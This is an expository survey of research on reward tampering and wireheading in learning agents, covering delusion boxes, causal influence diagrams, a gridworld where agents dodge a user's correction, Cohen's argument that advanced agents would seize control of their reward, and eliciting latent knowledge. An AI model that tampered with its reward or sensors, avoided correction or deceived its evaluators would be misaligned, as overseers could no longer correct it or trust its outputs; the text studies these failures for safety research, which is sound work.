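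The agent then switches to its permanent utility function, which gives 1 when its guess $a$ equals "the environment variable that is not observed". In the learned model, that variable is $r$. The agent can guess $r$ from its last view of $s$ when the box is off, but when the box is on it must extrapolate from older observations, and the random flips gradually make its estimate less accurate. Under Hibbard's equations, its guesses would be right 99% of the time after one blind step, about 94% after ten, 72% after seventy and close to 50% after several hundred. The agent therefore leaves the box off. Hibbard's later book gives the accuracy with the box off as 99%, but that is slightly too low, because $r$ always equals the $s$ that the agent has just seen.

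In the second world, the agent must predict a variable it can see. The variable $s$ keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. An agent that has seen the current value when it guesses the next is right on three steps in four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of $s$ and averages 0.5.

Here the agent's choice depends on whether its utility function refers to the variable $s$ or to the observation $o$ that normally displays $s$. An agent that scored itself on how well its guess matched $o$ could use the box to make $o$ display that guess.

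| The guess must match | Average with the box off | Average with the box on |
|---|---|---|
| The world's variable, $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The agent's observation, $o$ | 0.875 | 1 |

The two utility functions are equivalent as long as the box stays off. This is why Hibbard's result doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau's. Their vulnerable agents have utility functions defined on observations, while Hibbard's utility also depends on the agent's actions, through a model of how those actions affect what the agent observes.

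### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard's general explanation is that model-based agents must keep observing the world to get the accurate estimates they need to maximise utility. He recognised an exception for an agent that has learned a perfect model of a deterministic world, since it gains nothing by continuing to look. His second world contains a milder exception. One look at each new value is enough for the whole four-step block, so the agent could turn the box on for the other three steps without losing anything. It would gain nothing either, but its utility function doesn't rule this out.

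Both examples also make information unusually valuable, because the agent scores points by guessing correctly. The apricot robot has a different goal. Squeezing the fruit has an 86% chance of raising its estimate that the fruit is real from 0.9 to 0.994 and a 14% chance of lowering it to about 0.32. The average is still 0.9, so the squeeze is worth making only because the robot can replace a suspicious fruit. If it couldn't replace the fruit, it would be indifferent between squeezing and not squeezing.

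Hibbard's examples support the conclusion that an agent with an accurate model can't expect to raise its utility by forging evidence, and that it has a reason to keep observing when what it learns could change what it does. They don't show that such an agent will always protect its view of the world. Later work on belief-based rewards used causal diagrams to examine the assumption that the model is accurate.

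### A goal written before the model exists

Hibbard said he had offered examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent can observe the world or blind itself, but its actions don't affect the hidden variables, so it can't, for instance, move an apricot or replace one with wax.

The harder practical problem is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In chess, the designer can program the whole model in advance and define utility on it directly. If nobody knows anything about the environment, Hibbard says, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls between these extremes, so the designer has to describe the target, perhaps with text or images, and rely on an algorithm to find the matching structure in the learned model.

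Hibbard gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. To use it, the agent must find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health. The description might match nothing in the model, or several things. Even in the first small world, "the environment variable that is not observed" works only because the model contains exactly one such variable. Hibbard assumed that a suitable matching algorithm would be available, and how to match a goal to a learned model remains a separate problem.

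The model may also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with a model this bad would have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. That is a fair reply for gross errors, but a robot with a very good model of kitchens could still mistake wax apricots for real ones.

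The natural remedy is to keep improving the model and update the utility function with it, but an agent that judges every plan by its present utility function may have a reason to block the updates, as Hibbard acknowledged in the later book. If the robot's current function counts wax fruit as apricots, a correction would lead it to produce fewer of the things it now values. Dewey's protection against tampering would then preserve the mistake. Hibbard's first solution was to divide the work between two agents, one that only observes and reports a model and another that acts.

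## Causal diagrams of when tampering pays

An agent has a reason to block an update only if it considers how the update would change its later choices. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna treated whether an agent considers this as a design decision. They used causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. For several kinds of agent, they worked out whether tampering could be a means to reward and which assumptions the answer depends on.

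### How to read a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A square is one of the agent's decisions, a diamond is a utility the agent maximises (here, a reward), and a circle is a chance node, which can be anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one node can affect another. A dotted arrow leads into a decision and shows what the agent knows when it decides.

The analysis's main rule is that influencing X can be a means to reward only if X lies on a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) from a decision to a reward. The apricot robot can't affect the weather, so no path leads from its decisions to the weather. It can scratch the plate, but no path leads from the scratch to the reward.

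*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the incentive behind this rule. In one example, a system recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. A post affects clicks directly, because some posts are more appealing, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. To isolate the indirect effect, suppose the user sees an ordinary post but holds the opinions that a political post would have produced. If the number of clicks depends on which post shaped the opinions, the system can gain clicks by influencing those opinions, and so has an "instrumental control incentive" on them.

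In problems with a single decision, this incentive provably can't exist without a path, and any diagram with a path is provably compatible with some set of probabilities under which the incentive exists. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect could be zero. For example, if a reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent gains nothing by altering it, even though the path is there.

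### Two places to tamper

Most reinforcement-learning models treat the reward function and the sensors as fixed. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna made them nodes that the agent's actions can affect. In their notation, $A_1$ is the agent's first action, and $S_2$, $O_2$ and $R_2$ are the world state, observation and reward that follow. $\Theta^R_2$ is the reward function in use at that point, and $\Theta^O_2$ is the relationship between the world state and the observation that the reward function receives.

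| How the action produces reward | Path | Apricot robot |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | Fetches an apricot |
| Tampering with the reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | Rewires the button |
| Tampering with the function's input | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Shows a photograph to a camera that determines the reward |

The reward function is usually a program running on a nearby computer. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use such a bug to set its own score. Input tampering changes the information the program receives without changing the program itself. For example, a self-driving car might stop driving after finding a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination.

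Exploiting a badly written reward function is a separate problem from tampering. If the observer's rule rewarded any orange fruit, a robot that served peaches would get reward without doing the task, but it would not have changed the rule or the observer's view.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

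$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on a particular tile. The initial function wrongly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values.

A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. It avoids the user, flips the diamond parameter so that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, and collects both. A goal area containing one rock and one diamond then gives it a reward of 2 per step, whereas the intended reward function would give 0.

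A current-reward-function agent scores the future with the function it has now. At step $k$, it replaces the standard objective on the left with the one on the right:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k)$$

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser follows the same principle, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 2007 for agents that can rewrite all their own code. It removes the motive to flip the diamond parameter for extra reward.

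The agent's behaviour still depends on what it assumes about its own later choices. Suppose it plans for changes to its reward function. It foresees that visiting the user would make it fetch diamonds, which its present function scores negatively. It therefore gathers rocks and protects the wrong function by avoiding the user and the parameter tiles. In the diagram, the path runs from the first action through the next reward function to the second action, and then to the state and the reward. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering here, because the user's plan for correcting the function assumed that the agent wouldn't avoid them.

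Now suppose the agent chooses each action as if its reward function would never change. It plans to fetch rocks and has no reason to avoid the user's tile, which is directly below its starting square. It walks over the tile, receives the correction and makes a new plan with the corrected function.

| Agent | User's tile | Final value of a rock | Final value of a diamond | Gathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
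| Standard | avoids it | +1 | +1 | both |
| Current function, plans for changes | avoids it | +1 | −1 | rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | walks over it | −1 | +1 | diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes does well partly because of the layout. It has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a distant corner, it would gather rocks. It may also waste effort by moving rocks into the goal area and later removing them, and it won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

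Whether an agent plans for changes or ignores them may depend on its learning algorithm. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally plan for changes, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. SARSA values an action by what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning values it by the best next action.

The conclusions also depend on assumptions, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence the function if it is private (it affects the world only through the agent's actions) and scores only world states. If the function also carries no information about how the world will develop, then for an agent that plans for such changes, any incentive to influence the function can only be to preserve it.

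These assumptions can fail in practice. If other parties can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans for such changes may also make one if the user's reaction would reveal something useful.

### Rewards that depend on the history or on beliefs

A current-reward-function agent can still feed its reward function false information. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile in effect tapes a small picture of a diamond to its lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

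Here, tampering makes it harder for the agent to steer, because it steers by the same observations that determine its reward. Ring and Orseau had noted this drawback. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that camera and still see where it was going, so the incentive to tamper would be stronger.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations. Claim 7 in the paper is that some history-based reward function avoids input tampering whenever a deterministic policy exists that reliably does the task. The proof uses a function that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In the grid, this function would give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and stopped. A designer who could write it would already know the solution and could program it directly, so Claim 7 shows that a suitable function exists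 without giving a practical way to find one. A history-based function also can't prevent the agent from replacing it, since it can't punish the agent once another function is in use.

The other remedy builds on Hibbard's proposal and computes the reward from the agent's belief state, $R(B_t;\Theta^R)$, so taping a picture to the lens needn't change the reward.

This makes the predictive model, which turns observations into beliefs, a new target for tampering. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that an apricot is real as (0.9, 0.1) but, after retraining, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of a real apricot would now give more reward for wax apricots. According to Claim 8, an agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its present model, even when the new one is better. According to Claim 9, an agent that ignores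 them has no incentive to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

Claim 9 makes Hibbard's division of labour between two agents unnecessary for this purpose, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the agent does the task. The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets, without altering the model. The paper argues that a stable model is interpretable "at least in principle", but gives no method for interpreting it.

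Observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Distinguishing wax from fruit doesn't help a model predict observations if no squeeze, cut or taste will ever show a difference. The grid meets this condition because trying to add a fifth picture removes all the pictures and clears the agent's view, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict what the agent will see. Belief-based rewards can therefore direct an agent toward the world state only as far as the agent can find out about it.

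### Agents that learn the intended reward

A current-reward-function agent that accepts correction doesn't look for it, but a direct learning agent does. This is because the direct learning agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact and tries to maximise that function. It can't change the fact, so its only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make that data more informative. In the first grid, it goes to the user immediately if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy, and it would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable.

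However, the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's data relate to it. The designer has to specify that relationship, and a mistake could make the agent ignore a valid correction. The incentive to gather information can also be dangerous, for instance if it leads the agent to forcibly interrogate the user.

A counterfactual agent instead optimizes the reward function it would have had if a fixed, safe policy had been acting. If the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the function, so it gathers diamonds. The agent needs an accurate model of how users make corrections, and it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

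*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had earlier reached a similar result by restricting the agent's actions. Its agent uses reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which doesn't prevent tampering on its own. Suppose a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. Both give 0 to a neutral position. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. It would treat the forged reward as evidence that losing was the goal, and so value this plan at 1.

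Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions that satisfy the following condition in every state $s$ the action might lead to:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

$B$ is the agent's probability of seeing reward $r$ in that state, and $C$ is its probability that the state is truly worth $r$. With the rigged sensor, $B$ gives probability 1 to a reward of 1 and $C$ gives only 1/3, so the condition forbids the plan. Losing honestly is allowed, but its value is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In general, they proved that the value of any permitted action $a$ is

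$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent can't gain by forging it. It can still learn from rewards that it hasn't forged.

One advantage over a history-based function, which has to recognise forbidden kinds of tampering, is that the designer doesn't have to list them. Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a 20-state model that combined five world conditions with four sensor settings. A standard agent always chose the setting that reported the highest reward. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

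The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires $B$ and $C$ to agree whenever the sensor is working properly, which the designer has to arrange, perhaps by using a few states known to be free of tampering. The condition removes the incentive to tamper, but it does not exclude every faulty sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 satisfies the condition in a state that is certain to be worth 0.

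### When the path runs through a person

If a person supplies the reward, that person is a chance node on the path from action to reward. The rater has to see the agent's output to judge it, so the output can affect the rater's preferences and mood as well as inform the rater. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that giving the rater an AI assistant may make deception harder but does not remove this path. It also adds a path through the assistant, which the agent may have an incentive to deceive.

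Some designs shorten the causal path from action to reward. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of where the action is likely to lead, without crediting the action for later rewards. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, so the agent has no reason to prepare a trick over several steps. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

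Other designs keep the path but leave it out of what the agent optimises. A path-specific objective excludes any clicks a recommender would gain by changing the user's preferences. The recommender then doesn't try to change those preferences or preserve them, much as the agent that ignored changes to its reward function neither sought nor avoided correction. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) notes the similarity to current-reward-function agents, which evaluate the future with a fixed reward function.

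Freezing the reward function creates a problem when people's wishes change for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that an agent that always optimises a person's initial reward function is likely to cause "reward lock-in", in which it keeps serving wishes the person no longer has.

### From the written objective to the learned goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* focuses "solely on outer alignment", the match between the intended task and the training objective the designer chooses. It doesn't cover failures of inner alignment, where the trained model pursues something other than that objective, so Claim 9 applies only to an agent that plans as its objective prescribes.

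*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps explain the gap. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on as before, but a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. By the same test, reinforcement-learning training is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't once it stops learning. The incentives in a diagram may therefore describe the training process better than the finished policy.

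*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposed a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing a system's utility function. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. The paper applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right kept running right when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end of the level.

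For the apricot robot, the informative test would be to guarantee the reward while the plate stays empty. If the robot then stopped fetching fruit, it had been working for the reward. But the robot has to learn about the guarantee, and how it learns can affect its behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4, for example, translated instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more suspicious, but the test, applied naively, implies that it had intended to teach the user.

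MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a score for how much better a proposed goal predicts behaviour than chance does. A mouse that chooses between left and right and always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score can't distinguish between goals that always favour the same behaviour.

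Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training condition but recommend very different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove that if a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. This can happen even if every reward in training was correct.

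They then applied the result to an evaluator who marks an AI's answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every optimal AI gives the answers the evaluator would give. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the AI may still learn to give the evaluator's answers. The second conclusion assumes that training doesn't favour any optimal agent over another. Real training methods may favour some, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

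## Why labelled data does not single out the intended state

Friedl and colleagues left open which agent a training process will produce when several fit the training equally well. Better data, such as more real apricots and more fakes marked as fakes, may not settle this. Taylor and colleagues explain why with the example of a system that learns to put food in a room. People could place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings good or bad, or someone in the room could press a button whenever food was there. The system might then find an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. As with the apricot, the training data fit the intended goal and the goal of producing those readings equally well.

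More sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that they would be enough against a highly capable system. The designer wants the goal to attach to a latent state, a cause of the data that no instrument records directly. But anything the designer tells the system about that state has to pass through a sensor or a labeller. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different answers fit all the data anyone could collect, so collecting more doesn't show which one is right.

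Taylor and colleagues suggest a way to use the system's own predictions. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, which gives one goal state $G$. The system then scores any state $S$ by its distance from $G$:

$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2$$

Here $\varphi$ compresses a state into a few numbers that predict future observations well. A photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale can give the same readings as a sandwich until the system moves the camera, so $\varphi$ should place this state far from one with a real sandwich. A delusion box is harder to rule out, because if it produces the same observations as a real sandwich after every later action, $\varphi$ may treat the box as a sandwich.

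They tentatively suggest forbidding $\varphi$ from changing sharply from one moment to the next. Just before entering the box, the system could still look around and find no sandwich, so that moment is far from $G$, and the next would have to be far from $G$ too. But putting a real sandwich on an empty table also changes the room quickly, so the restriction would somehow have to allow that change while still ruling out the jump on entering the box.

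### Three ways to teach a system what a bridge is

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three things that the labels could apply to when a system learns to build bridges from examples.

The simplest approach is to define the goal on the observations. A neural network learns to distinguish recordings of successful bridge-building from everything else, and the system aims to produce observations that the network classifies as success. Like the earlier agents with goals defined on observations, this system has an incentive to fake them, for example by playing a video of a bridge to its own camera. The designer can add negative examples with a television in the picture, but these cover only the tricks the designer thought of. The rest of the system may also keep learning while the classifier stays fixed, so it could find new tricks that the classifier wasn't trained to reject.

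The labels could instead attach to states of a world model. The system first learns to predict the world without any goal, and a separate classifier then learns which states of that model count as bridge-building. Hibbard had assumed that some algorithm could do this matching. One advantage is that the system, like Hibbard's agent, might reject a trick nobody had shown it. The system can also relearn the classifier from the original examples if the model changes.

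However, an accurate model of the world also includes the people who label the examples, so the system could learn the goal "a situation that people recorded for this system and labelled a bridge". This goal fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does, because it matches every example by definition, while "a bridge" fails to match any example that was labelled by mistake. A system that adopted it could succeed by getting people to produce more positive labels, whether or not there was a bridge.

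Negative examples can't solve this problem. If people film a television showing a bridge and label it "not a bridge", it is a negative example under both candidates, under one because there is no bridge and under the other because people gave it a negative label. Only an example with both a positive and a negative label could distinguish them.

A reader asked Demski whether this was just overfitting, as when a system that learns the piano in a green room concludes that playing requires green walls. A lesson in a blue room would correct that error, but more examples can't correct a system that mistakes the label for the intended state, because every new example comes with a label.

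In Demski's third approach, people judge the system's hypotheses, perhaps by classifying invented scenes. One scene might contain a bridge in a world without people. This scene fits the label if the label means "a bridge", but not if it means "what people recorded and labelled". To ask such questions, though, the system has to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

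### How labels change the odds

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a learner considers two hypotheses: $B$, that a label depends on whether there is a bridge, and $V$, that it depends on whether the scene looks like a bridge on camera. Under either hypothesis, each label has a 1% chance of being flipped at random. The learner starts with a probability of 0.1 for $B$ and 0.9 for $V$, or odds of 1 to 9.

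In ordinary scenes, both hypotheses give each label $\ell_i$ the same probability. After a data set $D$ of $n$ labels, the odds are

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(V \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(V)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\ell_i \mid B)}{P(\ell_i \mid V)} = \frac{1}{9}\times 1^n = \frac{1}{9}.$$

A million labels leave the odds exactly where they began.

Now an engineer paints a bridge on a canvas so well that it looks real on camera, walks up to it and labels it "not a bridge". This label has probability 0.99 under $B$ and 0.01 under $V$, so the odds in favour of $B$ are multiplied by 99 and become 11 to 1. This single diverging case raises the probability of $B$ from 10% to about 92%. The size of the increase depends on how much the learner trusts the label. If it thought such labels were right only 60% of the time, the factor would be 1.5 and the probability of $B$ would reach only 14%.

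A mistaken label can shift the odds just as far in the other direction. If a second labeller looks only at the camera picture and calls the canvas a bridge, the odds return to 1 to 9. The engineer's label is also no evidence for $B$ over a third hypothesis, $L$, under which a label depends on what the labeller concludes. The engineer concluded that there was no bridge, so $B$ and $L$ predicted the same label.

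### The message and what it refers to

The engineer chose that diverging case, but an agent that can act may create its own. Its only label is then the reward it receives. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an ideal agent that learns about its goal from observations. They find that "it can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

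In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays a number correctly measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the display and passes the number to an agent as its reward. On the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, and on the "proximal" model, it equals the number the camera sees. Both models explain all past rewards. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. No such experiment can refute the proximal model, because every reward comes through the camera. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop people from interfering, even though the box measured exactly what they wanted.

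The designers could press a button to mark the paper as a mistake. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, on which reward equals the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks designers might be able to add enough complications that the agent dismisses the proximal model altogether, and would like people to study this.

The argument depends on six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents. Cohen discusses where each could fail, both in the interview and in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

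| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that need no reasoning about the source of reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning | Pessimistic agents, or agents that stay close to imitating people |
| It has no large initial bias against the proximal model | An agent that has only ever seen chess |
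| It can test the two models cheaply | Agents with short horizons, or agents that have stopped learning |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out | An agent confined in a sealed room with its operator |
| It can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | AI that never becomes so capable |

The first four assumptions concern what the agent comes to pursue, and the last two concern whether it could overpower people who object. The third is about prior odds. For a chess program, the model "winning brings reward" is much simpler than one containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Cohen expects the difference in simplicity to be small for agents whose work already requires detailed models of computers and cameras.

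Alex Turner objects to the idea that agents want reward. One of the podcast's hosts compared his view to breeding from the best dog in each litter, which changes the dogs without any dog having to know about the selection. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To succeed, it must learn from the score what counts as success, so it has to pursue the score deliberately. Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works.

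The example shows that such an agent must use reward as information. It is weaker evidence that the agent would tamper with the reward, since a person can use the score to learn a game without wanting to rig the scoreboard. Whether training would extend the agent's strategy to tampering is an empirical question that the six assumptions don't settle.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

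So far, the system's model has contained bridges, and the only question has been whether the system would connect the labels to them. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* considers the case where the model contains nothing that matches what people mean. Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, people want strangers they will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy.

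Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is taking place, but few of the pictures show it. People rank such a world low if they notice mass graves, but not otherwise, so the AI may conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. The rankings have the same problem as labels based on sensor readings, because they depend on what people notice.

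A person who values the happiness of ghosts raises a different problem. An AI that uses the person's model of the world may predict badly, but its own more accurate model may have no variable for the happiness of ghosts. Trees are easier because examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien mind would have a reason to represent what they have in common.

Demski replied that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching one model to another. People have experience with valuing things that turn out not to exist, and an AI could learn which ways of handling such cases they would endorse. This avoids having to find something in the AI's model that corresponds to a ghost, but the AI would still have to learn what people endorse from what they say and do.

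### What the model knows and what a person would conclude

Even if a model represents the right state, people may not be able to get it to report that state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses sequences whose forecasts look good to people. In some of these sequences, a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor probably has to represent the theft in some form to forecast the video correctly.

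Christiano and colleagues would therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the answers for simple scenes. Training might produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answers in simple scenes, so their training loss is identical. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the simulator fits their labels better. When the thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

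"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then considers ways to improve the data. Someone could operate the vault, secretly tamper with it and label the result, so that the labels cover tricks an ordinary viewer would miss. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that draws the best conclusion available from human concepts, since that reporter could also spot the operator's trick. AI assistants could help people learn new concepts, but the predictor might still learn things faster than people with that help could explain them. People could instead adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond.

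Friedl and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which the fallible evaluator is an engineer who labels every code snippet in the training data correctly but would miss subtle bugs in deliberately deceptive code. Their impossibility result covers training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their examples show that no method they considered is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about current models. It inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses.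 In weak models, stated probabilities were much poorer summaries.

The other result concerns a model that had learned to exploit fictional flaws in its reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trained it to answer questions as a separate "honest persona", which detected the exploits with 96% accuracy. An outside reader couldn't have recognised these exploits, so simulating such a reader would not explain the result. The paper acknowledges that the persona probably relied partly on shortcuts, because another model had generated the persona's training data. The experimenters also knew which exploits to look for, whereas Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about facts that nobody can check.

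### Simplicity

If the data leave the odds unchanged, the learner's prior probabilities decide the outcome. These may favour the intended state, because "a bridge" seems simpler than a description that also includes labellers and their habits. In the illustration, suppose that $L$ takes ten more binary digits to describe than $B$, and that each extra digit halves the prior probability. $B$ then starts 1,024 to 1 ahead, and correct labels never reduce that lead. But two labelling mistakes that $L$ predicts and $B$ doesn't would put $L$ ahead, because they would shift the odds towards $L$ by a factor of $99 \times 99 = 9{,}801$.

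Experiments fit this picture fairly well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors. The strong models are more likely to reproduce systematic errors, because a simple rule such as agreeing with the user can fit many of them at once.

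Harris and colleagues tried to make the labeller's faults explicit. They trained a language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, with a prompt describing how suggestible the evaluator was. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the suggestibility. They then told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a setting absent from training. It wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, although in three of the nine training runs the model kept its original habit of agreeing. Some diverging cases in the training data were well labelled, because rejecting a wrong answer earned more whenever accepting it earned less than 1. The model therefore had to extend a pattern already present in its rewards, which is easier than discovering a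 distinction absent from them.

In the vault example, the honest reporter may not be the simpler one. It has to translate the predictor's internal state, which can become more complex as the predictor grows, while the complexity of simulating a person stays roughly fixed. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because an honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. They also consider making the reporter answer before the predictor has computed the final video. That could fail if a thief first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The reporter could determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place.

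Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among the scenes a person would find plausible.

### Shared concepts

Another reply is that different minds in the same world tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions about observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a "natural latent" if it satisfies two conditions:

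- $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known.
- $X_1$ alone determines $\Lambda$, and so does $X_2$.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium. Either portion reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. If one agent's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent, the other agent's hidden variables must determine it, provided those variables also account for everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. This is because $\Lambda$ can be read from either observation, so it is part of what the two share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, and that approximate versions of the results hold.

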